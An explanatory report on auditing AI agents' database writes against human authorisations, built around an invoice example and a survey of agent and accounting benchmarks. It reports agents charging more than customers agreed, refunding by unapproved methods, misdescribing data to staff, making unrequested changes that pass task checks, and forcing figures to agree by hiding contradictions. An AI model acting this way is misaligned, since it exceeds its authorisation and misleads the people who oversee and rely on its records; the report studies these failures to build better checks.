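A database constraint tests only the database's own contents, such as whether debits equal credits or whether an account exists. Suppose two companies have identical ledgers, each with an entry that debits £4,000 to repairs, but one manager authorised "repairs" and the other authorised "office equipment". The entry is right in the first company and wrong in the second, but any constraint gives the same result in both because the contents are the same. A constraint could distinguish the two cases only if the databases also held something that differed between them.

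A company can therefore store the authorisation in the database too. If the approved fields sit in their own table, a constraint can require every journal entry to agree with an approved row, and the software will reject the repairs entry. This turns part of the external question into an internal one and is well worth doing. However, the constraint can't check whether the approved row matches what the manager decided. An agent that can write to the approvals table could enter matching values in both places.

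Clark and Wilson required someone to verify that trusted data consistently represent the real world, but a program that reads only the database cannot do so. One group at the workshop proposed an integrity verification procedure modelled on auditors' confirmations, in which an auditor writes to the other party to a transaction and asks whether it agrees. For invoice 1187, this would mean asking the manager what she authorised, or asking Harrow what it is owed. Harrow could confirm the £4,800 but would not know which account the company should debit.

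Katzke and Ruthberg report that the workshop found the model a useful first approximation, but incomplete and not wholly consistent. Participants pointed out that a system can be in balance after an error has occurred, so it also needs procedures for correcting invalid data. They also discussed how to audit a system that never stops. At any moment some transactions are half finished, so the auditor takes a snapshot, lists the unfinished items and clears them against later snapshots. An auditor of an agent needs the same kind of list. If the manager approved an invoice at five o'clock and the agent has not posted it by six, the invoice is work in progress. It becomes an omission only if it is still missing after the agreed deadline.

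### When two values count as equal

The definition requires partners to "agree", which is a looser condition than having identical characters. For each field, the auditor can write down the set S of values that the authorisation permits. A stored value v agrees with the authorisation if

v ∈ S

that is, if v is one of those values. For the amount on invoice 1187, S contains only £4,000 plus £800 VAT. If the manager had authorised "up to £5,000", S would contain every amount up to that limit, though the source document would still fix the one to record.

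Rounding can enlarge S slightly. Suppose an invoice lists three items at £33.33 each, with VAT at 20%. The VAT on each item is £6.666, which rounds to £6.67, making £20.01 for all three. The VAT on the total of £99.99 is £19.998, which rounds to £20.00. If the supplier uses one method and the accounting software uses the other, the stored VAT will differ from the printed VAT by a penny even though nobody has made a mistake. The auditor can therefore allow a penny per line, but not 1% of the invoice, which would let an unexplained £48 through on Harrow's. She should also add up the differences she has allowed, since differences that are always in the same direction suggest a fault in the software.

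An entry in a foreign currency needs two comparisons. If an invoice is for €5,000 and the company keeps its books in pounds, the stored record should hold both the €5,000 and its value in pounds. The euro amount has to match exactly, including the currency code. The value in pounds depends on the exchange rate. At £0.86 to the euro the entry is £4,300, and at £0.87 it is £4,350. If company policy fixes the source and date of the rate, only one of these is correct.

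Names are a poor basis for comparison. "Harrow Ltd", "Harrow Limited" and "HARROW LTD." are probably one company, while "Harrow Ltd" and "Harrow (Leeds) Ltd" may be two. Supplier numbers are more reliable, so the auditor should find the number of the supplier the manager called "Harrow" and compare it with the number in the entry. But a supplier list can contain the same company under two numbers. An agent could then post invoice 1187 under both, and a duplicate check that matches on supplier number and invoice number would miss the second entry.

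The hardest cases are when competent accountants disagree. Suppose Harrow's invoice is for a new motor that should keep an old printer running for another three years. One accountant might treat it as a repair and another as an improvement to the equipment. If the manager named an account and had the authority to choose it, the auditor should check the record against that account. If she didn't name one, and no company rule or custom settles the question, the agent should have asked.

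The auditor can test for this by having two accountants choose an account from the message and the invoice before they see the agent's entry. If they agree and the agent chose a different account, the entry has the wrong account. If they disagree, the auditor should put the entry in a separate category, because there is no right answer to measure it against. An audit of 100 entries might then report four entries with the wrong account and six entries that the agent should have referred to someone, a distinction that a single error rate of 4% or 10% would hide.

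### Comparing final states

People who test agents before use also have to compare what an agent did with what it should have done, and many look only at the end result. An influential test of this kind is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), in which an agent serves the customers of an online shop or an airline.

A language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent cannot see. The agent has a written policy and a set of tools for reading and changing the database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one that correct work would have produced. The agent scores 1 if the two are identical and its messages contained every figure the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle for $54.04. The agent can ask questions in any order and look up anything, as long as the only change it makes is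 the correct return, refunded to the correct card.

This works only if each task has a single correct outcome. If the script doesn't say which card the customer prefers, the simulated customer may answer differently from run to run, and two correct runs can leave different databases. Yao and colleagues therefore revised the scripts repeatedly. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected every task on which the agent rarely or never succeeded.

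In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks, but these scores are now out of date. τ²-bench later added a telecoms company, and researchers now use τ³-bench.

Final-state comparison detects most of the mismatches in the table above, because an omitted return, a wrong card or a second refund leaves the wrong data in the database. But it checks only the final data, whereas D contains every change, including intermediate ones. If an agent overwrites a customer's address and then restores it, the final database may be exactly as it should be, but any parcel the company's software sent in the meantime will have gone to the wrong address.

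Yao and colleagues pointed out that a perfect score might be necessary but not sufficient for success. The agent might return the water bottle without asking the customer to confirm, which the policy forbids, and still score 1. If the policy makes the customer's confirmation the act that authorises the return, this is a mismatch under the definition, because A is empty and D contains an unauthorised extra. The test doesn't detect the mismatch because its author wrote the expected database beforehand, knowing what the customer wanted.

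### Correct outcomes by forbidden routes

Several research groups have since counted how often agents reach the right outcome in the wrong way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, who work at the travel technology company Amadeus, ran three models released in 2025 on τ-bench, with four attempts at each task. They then gave the complete transcripts to GPT-5, which judged each one on six points:

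- whether the agent's actions complied with the policy
- whether it described the policy correctly
- whether it did what it said it had done
- whether it reported data from the tools correctly
- whether it respected the customer's wishes
- whether it answered the customer's questions

Each of the six points scores 1 or 0. The researchers multiply the original score by all six, so a single violation turns a success into a failure. They use the term "corrupt success" for a run that has the right outcome but at least one violation.

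| Model | Retail: right outcome | Retail: and no violation | Airline: right outcome | Airline: and no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the task area. The stricter scoring also changed the models' ranking. In retail, Mistral beat Kimi on outcomes alone but fell behind once violations were counted.

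The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes that the judge flagged in the airline tasks and confirmed 124 of them. This check could not reveal violations that the judge had missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which may have helped its score.

In one of these cases, the customer agreed to pay $69 and the agent charged $209. The run earned full marks, so the final database must have matched what the test's author expected. Perhaps $209 was the correct fare and the agent had misquoted it, but the customer had still authorised only $69.

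In another test, a customer moved to a cheaper flight and asked for the difference as a certificate. When the software rejected this, the agent sent $2,580 to the customer's gift card without asking. The test's author happened to expect the gift card. The Harrow entry that the agent moved to December after the November books closed follows the same pattern.

An auditor who builds A from what the customer agreed to would find both cases in the ordinary way, one as a wrong amount and the other as a wrong refund method. She would need the conversation to do this, because the database shows only a $209 charge and a refund to a gift card.

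Other corrupt successes leave no trace in the entry. By the researchers' counts, 95 of the 178 errors in the 131 cases were misstatements of policy or data. One agent said that a flight left at 5 p.m. when the tool had returned 11 p.m. In another case, a caller falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member, but then transferred her to a human colleague with a note describing her as Gold. The database was correctly left unchanged, but the colleague might approve compensation because of that note. The resulting entry would then match an authorisation that was properly given but based on false information.

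Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring treats all violations as equally serious, so an incomplete explanation of a ticket rule counts as much as an unauthorised charge. The figure of 27% to 78% therefore includes more than missing authorisations, and the share of correct-looking records that lack an authorisation is probably much lower.

They also found faults in the test, whose expected final states can leave out acceptable outcomes. In one conversation, a simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent rightly refused and offered her a new flight. She accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could book it. The agent scored 1 because the database had not changed. Had it made the booking, it would have scored 0, because the test's author had not thought of that solution.

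### Which violations matter to an auditor

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to turn an agent's standing instructions into a list of rules and then checks each run against them. It also predicts the sequence of tool calls the task should need. Sharma, Barke and Zorn applied it to 424 runs of τ²-bench by three older models. For the airline, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about what the agent may say and 36 about the order of its steps.

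One of those models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had 58 runs with a perfect score, and AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them (83%). Many of the violations were minor. Of the 723 that the tool recorded across all the model's runs, successful or not, 449 consisted of writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call, which the instructions forbade. Another seven were subjective comments, such as telling a customer, after cancelling two duplicate bookings, that her itinerary "now makes more sense".

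None of this affects whether the record is right or who authorised it. Writing to the customer during a tool call could matter if the agent announced success before the software had replied, but in the example Sharma and colleagues give, the agent said only that it was about to cancel the bookings.

The rarer violations are more serious. In seven instances, o4-mini changed a customer's account without first verifying who the customer was. Even if every stored field matches the caller's request, an auditor should treat these changes as unauthorised unless other evidence identifies the caller.

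In 30 cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed data without re-checking it afterwards. If the change succeeded, the record is right, but if it had failed silently, the agent would have reported a success that had not happened. In another 11 cases, an agent did arithmetic in its reply when its instructions required a calculator tool. An auditor can redo the sum, and if it is right, as it is in one case ($248 + $259 = $507), she has no mismatch to report. Both habits are still relevant to how far the agent's future entries can be trusted.

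The same test applies to tool calls that the software rejects. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often every call in a run was valid when the agent made it, meaning that the tool existed, the values had the right form and any earlier step the call depended on had taken place. The paper used fixed rules instead of a language model to judge validity, and accepted any valid sequence of calls. On 200 tasks from BFCL, a function-calling test, a GPT-5.4 agent following an unchecked plan succeeded in 94% of runs. Only 47% of its runs were valid throughout, so at least half of its successful runs included an invalid call. When a second step checked the plan before the agent acted, 94% of runs were valid throughout.

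A rejected call changes nothing in the database, so it isn't a mismatch. But the agent may then change a date or a refund method to get past the error, so an auditor with limited time could reasonably start with the entries that follow a rejection.

### The case for judging results only

Some people would leave the agent's steps out of the audit altogether. Yao and colleagues chose to compare databases because the comparison is fast and objective, whereas human judgements of a conversation are slow and vary between judges. An agent can do the same job correctly in many ways, so a check on its steps may penalise a good method that the rule's author did not foresee. Companies' rules also vary widely in importance. Sharma and colleagues themselves ask whether an agent that skips the calculator for an easy sum is making a mistake or sensibly saving effort. They add that one mistake can break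 several overlapping rules and so be counted more than once, and that people who are warned about every trivial violation will stop reading the warnings.

There is also evidence that many wrong entries come from conversations that look proper, so checking how the agent behaved cannot replace checking what it recorded. Sharma and colleagues used the score for the agent's compliance with its output rules to predict which runs had failed, and a cut-off of 65 out of 100 caught only 48% of the failed runs.

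These are good reasons to begin with the stored data, and for most fields of most entries the auditor can stop there. If the category is "office equipment" in both the manager's message and the ledger, the entry is correct however many times the agent searched the supplier list. But the auditor can only make this comparison if she knows what the right result is. Whoever writes a test supplies that result, but in live work the auditor has to find it in the steps that created the authorisation: who gave the instruction, whether that person was entitled to give it, what the approval screen showed, and whether the values changed afterwards. Those steps are part of A, and without them the auditor has nothing to compare D with.

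The agent's other steps belong in a different kind of report. Suppose it never opens Harrow's PDF, copies the amounts from the covering email, and happens to get every field right. The entry for invoice 1187 matches, so the auditor should pass it. She should also tell whoever runs the agent that it isn't reading the invoices, because the next covering email may contain a typing error.

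## How often agents record the wrong thing

In published tests of AI models on accounting work, the share of wrong results ranged from about one in six to more than nine in ten. The range is wide because what counts as one result differs between tests. In some, the model does one short piece of bookkeeping, such as choosing the account for a transaction. In others, it produces all of a small business's entries over a month or a year, or completes a month-end job with a dozen parts that all have to be right. None of the tests measured an agent posting live invoices for a company.

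### Replaying the entries

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on bookkeeping for invented businesses. Each model received bundles of roughly 8 to 35 documents, including invoices, bank statements, contracts and some irrelevant papers that should not lead to any entry, along with opening balances and a list of permitted accounts. For each bundle, it had to return the journal entries, the documents supporting each entry, and a balance sheet listing what the business owned and owed at the end of the period.

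People wrote the business scenarios and accounting rules. A program then combined them into bundles and computed the correct answers. Of the 710 bundles, 480 have a correct set of books. The other 230 contain a deliberate contradiction, such as an invoice whose lines do not add up to its total. For these, the model should report the contradiction and produce no balance sheet.

The researchers compared each balance sheet the model reported with the correct one. They also replayed the model's journal entries, which means a program ignored the model's totals and applied the entries to the opening balances, as accounting software would. If the replayed balance sheet is right and the reported one is wrong, the model chose suitable entries but added them up incorrectly.

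| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Replayed balance sheet correct | Entries submitted, as a share of those expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

For four of the models, the replayed score is 26 to 41 points higher than the reported one. The replayed score is the better measure of a data-entry agent, because accounting software, not the agent, calculates the totals in the ledger. Even by that score, the best model's entries led to a wrong balance sheet in 45% of bundles.

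The agent may have got far fewer than 45% of its entries wrong, because a single wrong amount can spoil the result for a whole bundle. One of the published bundles needs 23 entries. An agent that gets each entry right 97% of the time, independently of the others, gets all 23 right about half the time. The replayed score can also miss mistakes. If a model posts a repair bill to cleaning costs, total expenses and the balance sheet stay the same.

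A certified accountant reviewed 143 of the bundles and rejected none. But the documents are clean text, without the handwriting, missing pages and scanning errors of real paperwork. The models also had to produce everything in one response, whereas an agent can look things up and correct itself. Five of the six models ran without extended reasoning and GPT-5 used a low reasoning setting, so current models would probably do better.

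### The right figures with the wrong document

On the 143 bundles, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries that had the correct accounts and amount. An entry passed only if its list of documents was exactly right, so a foreign invoice cited without the exchange-rate notice counted as wrong. Stronger instructions to cite carefully lowered the error rate by 1.4 percentage points, while removing every document that was not evidence lowered it by 26.4. The errors seem to come from difficulty telling similar documents apart, rather than from missing the instruction to cite evidence.

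Tumpati and colleagues also counted Gemini's errors across the 480 bundles with correct books, using categories that correspond roughly to the kinds of mismatch defined earlier.

| Mismatch | Errors |
|---|---|
| Wrong evidence link | 3,890 |
| Omission | 1,033 |
| Extra entry or duplicate | 584 |
| Wrong value | 202 |
| Wrong account | 85 |

The figure for wrong accounts is probably too low. The scoring program pairs a model's entry with an expected one only if they differ in a single respect, so an entry with both the wrong account and the wrong document is left unmatched and counted as one omission and one extra. Since Gemini cited the wrong documents for about half of its otherwise correct entries, a similar share of its wrong-account entries may have been counted this way. The table does not include wrong periods because the researchers did not score dates.

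An auditor should therefore look up the invoice by its supplier and number instead of relying on the document the agent attached.

### Making the books agree

The researchers then tried to help the models correct their totals. A program replayed a model's entries and showed the model where the result differed from the balance sheet it had reported, such as reported current assets of $48,500 when the entries implied $51,300. The program did not reveal the correct answer, and the model could revise its work once.

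This raised the share of correct reported balance sheets by 30 to 33 points in the three models tested. It worked best where only the totals were wrong. One revision corrected 84% of Gemini's 45 bundles of that kind, while having a program pick the most consistent of three fresh drafts corrected 29%.

The same feedback made the models worse at reporting contradictions. The share they correctly identified fell by 17 percentage points for Qwen and 52 for Claude Haiku. It fell by 13 for Gemini, which could be chance. Tumpati and colleagues suggest that when a model has overlooked a contradiction, the feedback gives it a list of differences to remove, so it tries to make the figures agree instead of checking whether the documents can be reconciled.

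Models miss many contradictions even without this feedback. The six models detected a problem in 80% of attempts and identified it correctly in 72%. They did so 98% of the time when a bank statement's closing balance did not follow from its transactions, but only 23% of the time when the business claimed back tax that the supplier's documents did not support, as with the £800 of VAT on Harrow's invoice.

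At worst, an agent could invent an entry to remove a difference. Suppose the agent failed to record a £480 payment to a supplier, so the ledger shows £480 more in the bank than the bank statement does. If the agent posts £480 to sundry expenses, the ledger and the statement agree and the entry balances, but the supplier's account still shows a debt that the company has paid. Under the definition of a match, the invented entry is an unauthorised extra. *FinBalance* doesn't show how often models do this, because it counted missed contradictions and not invented entries. An auditor can look for entries with no source document that the agent posted during a reconciliation for exactly the amount of the difference.

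Two records can also agree because both lack the same item. In a sample task from *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a law firm had paid $23,500 to outside lawyers for work on a client's case. The firm had booked the payment as an expense when it should have booked it as an asset, a cost advanced for the client. Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 compared the firm's list of such advances with the ledger, found a balance of zero in both, and reported that the ledger needed no adjustment. The model never opened the document that showed how to treat the cost.

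### Correct once and correct every time

*APEX-Accounting* is a test of 160 month-end tasks in ten simulated companies. Mercor, which sells training data written by professionals, built it with Ramp, a company with its own accounting agent. The agent being tested receives a short request, finds the relevant files itself, and can use spreadsheets, email, code and a simple accounting system. Accountants wrote the tasks and a checklist for each, averaging about 14 yes-or-no criteria. Each of nine models attempted every task eight times. The table shows the four highest-scoring models.

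| Model | Criteria met | Tasks solved in a single try | Tasks solved at least once in eight | Tasks solved all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |

On the 26 tasks that consist of data entry, such as posting bills and journal entries, the best agent met 58.6% of the criteria. Partial credit is of limited use to an auditor, because an entry for invoice 1187 with the right supplier, date and amounts but the wrong account would meet most of its criteria and still be wrong. The other columns count a task as solved only if the agent met every criterion.

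The difference between solving a task once and solving it every time shows how the failures are distributed. If an agent had the same chance p of solving every task, then over eight independent tries

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)⁸

chance of eight successes = p⁸

With Fable 5's single-try success rate of 9.5%, the formulas give about 55% of tasks solved at least once and practically none solved in every run. The actual figures were 20.1% and 1.9%, so its successes were concentrated in about a fifth of the tasks, where it succeeded in roughly half of its runs. For 58% of the tasks, no model succeeded in any run.

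Solving a task at least once in eight tries is useful only if somebody can recognise the correct attempt. In live work, the agent posts each invoice once, and there is no answer key. If a supplier sends a similar invoice every month, the agent must succeed eight times in a row to get eight months of entries right. An agent that is right 90% of the time has a 43% chance of doing so, and one that is right 99% of the time has a 92% chance. One successful trial before a company starts using an agent is therefore weak evidence that it will record the next invoice correctly.

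The best model solved 2.6% of tasks, or about four, in all eight attempts (95% confidence interval 0.6% to 5.2%). That is too few to rank the models reliably on this measure, but all of them clearly scored low.

Accuracy also does not reliably predict consistency. Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* compares 13 agents over repeated runs of the airline tasks described earlier. The most accurate agent, at 83%, also had the most consistent outcomes, scoring 0.77. But an agent with 78.5% accuracy scored 0.50 for consistency, while one with 59.2% accuracy scored 0.65.

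Benchek and colleagues had a language model classify 74 poor runs by the three leading models. Faulty reasoning accounted for 59% to 79% of failures, depending on the model, and none came from misusing a tool. The models often found the right documents and calculated the right intermediate figures, then applied the wrong rule to them. In one case Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written authorisation and released $15,000 that the charity held for a restricted purpose. Other runs reached a correct result and later dropped or contradicted it. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* gives the example of a model that finds a discrepancy early in the job and then leaves it out of its final journal entry.

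These scores are indirect evidence about stored records, because the language model that grades each task is given only the agent's final message, not the records themselves. An agent could post the wrong entry, describe the right one and pass. The grading itself seems sound, since it matched the majority judgement of three human experts on 97% of 1,687 criteria.

Mercor and Ramp also have a commercial interest in the result. Benchek and colleagues conclude that progress will come mainly from improving the models, including by training them specifically for accounting, and Mercor sells training data. Ramp benefits if customers believe that a general-purpose model is not enough. These interests are no reason to think the figures are false, but most of the tasks are private, so outsiders can check only the ten that Mercor has published.

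### Results for newer models

The top score has risen since July, when it was 56.4% of criteria. By November 2026, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reported a top score of 71.5%. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* attributes this score to Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 about a point behind. Some of the rise may come from a change of tasks, since the test now has 100 instead of 160. Mercor still says the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try, and its summary gives no new figure for solving a task eight times out of eight.

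Consistency may have improved more than those pages show. In a test of banking, consulting and law work, Mercor (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra solved 56.3% of tasks on all four attempts. That figure cannot be used as an accounting result, because the tasks are different and succeeding four times is easier than succeeding eight times.

Mercor also runs τ³-Banking, which is closer to an audit of stored records because it grades agents on what they changed in the bank's systems. The agents handle 97 customer-support tasks, such as resolving disputes, under about 700 policy documents. The best model in November, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 59.8%, give or take about eight points.

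### Errors that carry over from month to month

Every task in *FinBalance* and *APEX-Accounting* starts afresh, so an agent never has to work with its own earlier mistakes. In AccountingBench, which the research group Penrose published in 2025, models instead had to close the books month after month, using a year of real financial data from a software company with revenue in the millions. Penrose compared their balances with those of a human accountant.

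Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) describes an experiment in which the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month, but later diverged by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models put some transactions in the wrong category and recorded others before they had understood the source data. They struggled to correct these mistakes, gave up, and introduced more.

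Newer models have replaced the ones Penrose tested, so the 15% is out of date, but errors can still accumulate in the same way. Each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances, and an agent that drafts from past entries may repeat a November mistake in January. An error rate measured on separate tasks doesn't capture this accumulation.

### From test scores to live work

Routine posting is easier than most of these tests. Benchek and colleagues started with 599 candidate tasks, on which leading models scored consistently high, and kept only those from the hardest simulated companies. The easiest bundles in *FinBalance* have about ten documents and only basic tax. Replaying Gemini's entries produced the correct balance sheet every time on those bundles, but only 46% of the time on the hardest ones. Harrow's invoice is more like the easy bundles.

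The tests leave out some of the difficulties of live work. *APEX-Accounting* excludes tasks in which the agent should refuse or ask a question because information is missing. An invoice that arrives with the instruction "book this as usual" may be such a task.

Tests of shorter jobs give higher scores. DualEntry, an accounting software company, tested 19 general-purpose models on 101 tasks such as classifying transactions and creating journal entries. The best was 77.3% accurate, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. In a later round, described in DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026), the best model still got about one task in six wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.2% but the later Opus 4.8 scored 75.3%, so upgrading an agent's model may not lower its error rate.

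Digits, another vendor, used real data when it asked 19 models to classify 17,792 transactions from more than 100 small businesses. None exceeded 70% accuracy, Public Accountant reported in 2025. Choosing an account for a transaction is similar to what an invoice agent does, but an agent with an invoice and a manager's message has more information. A bank transaction often shows little more than a merchant's name, so a taxi fare might be staff travel or a cost of serving a customer. Digits has since tested models on 2,000 transactions and claims in the headline of *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* that they now outperform outsourced accountants. Both vendors sell products that they present as more reliable than a general-purpose model.

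There is less evidence from live use. Xero's accuracy figure of about 96% comes from real customers but leaves out errors that nobody corrected. Public Accountant also describes a Stanford–MIT study in which accountants who used AI bookkeeping software closed their books 7.5 days sooner, with no loss of quality. Those accountants were still doing the job themselves, so the study doesn't measure the error rate of an agent that posts entries without review. A company that wants to know its agent's error rate has to check a sample of the agent's entries, and repeat the check when the model or its settings change.

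## Comparing instructions with stored records, step by step

Each check compares an authorisation with what the database holds, whether a company checks every entry or only a sample. The procedure has seven steps, and the company must take the first two before there is anything to audit.

1. Write each authorisation as a set of fields, with an identifier, before the agent acts.
2. Store the identifier with the entry.
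3. After the write, fetch the stored entry and every other change from the session, through access that the agent lacks.
4. Convert both sides to the same format.
5. Compare from instruction to record, then from record to instruction.
6. Classify each item as a match, a mismatch or undetermined.
7. Correct each mismatch with a reversing entry.

### Four invoices and five entries

Suppose the manager authorises four invoices one morning. The amounts include VAT.

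| Identifier | Supplier | Invoice | Account | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Harrow Ltd | 1187 | Office equipment | £4,800 |
| A2 | Calder Print | 306 | Marketing | £1,250 |
| A3 | Denby Cleaning | 92 | Cleaning | £360 |
| A4 | Orton Telecom | 7741 | Telephone | £180 |

By the evening, the agent has added five entries to the ledger.

| Entry | Identifier | Supplier | Invoice | Account | Amount |
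|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | A1 | Harrow Ltd | 1187 | Repairs | £4,800 |
| 502 | A2 | Calder Print | 306 | Marketing | £1,250 |
| 503 | A3 | Denby Cleaning | 92 | Cleaning | £360 |
| 504 | A3 | Denby Cleaning | 92 | Cleaning | £360 |
| 505 | None | Harrow Ltd | None | Delivery | £150 |

The authorised fields can't come from the agent's own tool call. If the agent picks the repairs account and the company copies the "authorised" account from that call, both tables will list repairs and the comparison will show no mismatch. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a check self-attestation. The agent may still draft the fields if the manager confirms them before the agent posts the entry.

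With the identifier, the auditor doesn't have to guess which message led to which entry. The posting software should copy it from the approval rather than let the model type it, because an agent could attach A1 to an entry that has nothing to do with invoice 1187. The auditor therefore uses the identifier to find a likely match and compares the other fields to check it.

### Reading back every change

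A read-back fetches the stored record after the write, by a route the agent does not control. The reply to the agent's tool call doesn't count as a read-back, since it may repeat the values the agent sent. An auditor can use a read-only database login or, with online accounting software, run an export from her own account.

She also needs more than the entry she expects to find. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an application approves changing the status of invoice 4711 to "paid". The agent's command makes this change but also sets off a trigger, a small program inside the database that runs whenever certain data change. The trigger adds a notification that nobody approved. Someone who read back only that invoice's row would see the new status but miss the notification.

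Agents also make unrequested changes themselves. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave agents an IT support task in which they had to stop at a step that required a committee's approval. The task's own checks covered whether an incident had reopened and whether the restricted change was still at the right stage. Khurdi compared the whole database before and after each run. Three models he had kept back for the final test made harmful, out-of-scope changes in 20 runs. The task's checks passed 18 of these runs, in which the agents had edited other fields, such as a description or the closing notes. Across all seven models he reported for this task, the checks passed 19 of 39 harmful runs. Khurdi designed his tasks to make such damage frequent, so these figures don't indicate how often it happens in ordinary work.

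Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, describe a simple way to find every change. They copy the tables before and after a run and match the rows by their permanent keys. A row found only in the later copy was added, a row found only in the earlier copy was deleted, and a row whose contents differ was modified. The run passes only if every difference either fits a change the task calls for, with the right number of rows, or lies in a field the testers chose to ignore, such as the time of the last update.

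Pysklo and colleagues give each run its own private copy of the software, so the agent causes every difference. In a live ledger, other users post entries at the same time, so the difference between a morning copy and an evening copy includes their work. Comparing copies also misses anything the agent changed and then changed back. The database's own log of every write solves both problems if it records the session behind each one. Filtering that log by the agent's user name may not be enough, because a trigger or a scheduled job can write under another name.

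Zhang and colleagues' software, EffectMatch, combines a write log with before-and-after copies and locks the tables in the meantime. It makes the comparison before the database commits the change, so a mismatch never takes effect. In 27 runs of three database tasks, the researchers planted extra writes, missing rows and altered values. EffectMatch stopped all 27 runs, whereas a rule that examined only the agent's commands stopped none. In a separate timing test on 18 business tasks, the median delay was about a millisecond. Because the researchers knew the approved result in each planted case, the fault test shows what the comparison can do when someone has recorded the authorisation correctly.

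### Comparing in both directions

Before comparing, the auditor converts amounts to pence, dates to one format, supplier names to supplier numbers and account names to account codes. She should keep any detail that distinguishes one entry from another. If her program strips letters from invoice numbers, for example, it will treat invoice 1187 and a credit note numbered 1187C as the same document. She must also compare the accounting date, which determines the month an entry belongs to, but she can ignore the time at which the software last saved the row.

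The comparison itself is short enough to write as a program. Here D is the list of changes from the read-back.

```
unpaired = all entries in D

for each authorisation a:                    # instruction to record
    candidates = unpaired entries with a's identifier
    if there are none:
        a is an OMISSION if D is complete, otherwise UNDETERMINED
    else:
        e = the candidate that agrees with a in most fields
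        remove e from unpaired
        a is a MATCH if every field of e has a permitted value,
        otherwise a MISMATCH in the fields that differ

for each entry e still in unpaired:          # record to instruction
    e is a DUPLICATE if it repeats a paired entry, otherwise an EXTRA
```

The auditor checks each instruction against the ledger and finds that A2 and A3 match, A1 is in the wrong account, and A4 has no entry. She then checks each ledger entry against the instructions and finds that entry 504 repeats entry 503 and that nobody authorised entry 505. With only the first check, she would have missed these two entries, worth £510, and with only the second she would have missed Orton's bill, because it has no entry.

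An entry without an identifier may be an authorised invoice whose identifier the agent lost, so she needs to check before calling it an extra. She can search for an authorisation with the same supplier and invoice number. A list of differences by field makes this faster. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of agents in 507 business cases, reports its results in this form and also flags duplicates and changes to unrelated records.

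The comparison should count records, not tool calls. Zhang and colleagues made agents' software repeat a write in 36 runs, and in 27 of them the stored data still matched the approval because the repeat had no further effect. For example, setting a customer's status to "active" a second time changes nothing. An auditor who counted calls in a log would wrongly report 27 mismatches.

Some items have to be left undetermined. The authorisation may not specify an account, or the auditor may be unable to see every table the agent could change. Zhang and colleagues classify a whole run as indeterminate whenever the evidence of its changes is incomplete, but an auditor can still classify some individual items. If she can read entry 501, she can report its wrong account as a mismatch even when she can't see other tables, though she can't rule out extra records. Counting undetermined items as matches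 would reward a company for keeping poor logs.

The program also works only if the authorisations are already stored as fields. If the manager left only a sentence, somebody has to turn it into fields first. A model could judge the sentence directly instead, but this introduces its own errors. Whether the authorisations need converting usually determines whether the auditor can compare every entry or only a sample.

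### Why an existing row proves little

A postcondition is a true-or-false test of the stored data that passes only if the intended change was made in full. The simplest test, whether a row for invoice 1187 exists, isn't a postcondition because it would accept both entry 501, which is in the wrong account, and an invoice for £400.

A check that only confirms the row exists would also pass a half-finished job. Recording an invoice can involve several systems, which no single database transaction covers, so the agent may post the entry and then fail to attach the PDF or mark the email as processed.

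Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, make the same point and propose a fuller test for an invoice:

C = (row exists) and (row.invoice = intended invoice) and (row.amount = intended amount)

C is true only if all three parts are true. This would catch the £400 error, but it would still pass entry 501, since the formula doesn't mention the account. It would pass the Denby invoice as well, because each of the two rows satisfies it. For invoice 1187, a test that covers the whole authorisation would be:

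```
exactly one entry has supplier = Harrow and invoice = 1187
and its account is office equipment
and its amounts are 4000.00 plus 800.00 VAT
and its date is in November
and its evidence link opens Harrow's invoice 1187
and nothing else changed in the session
```

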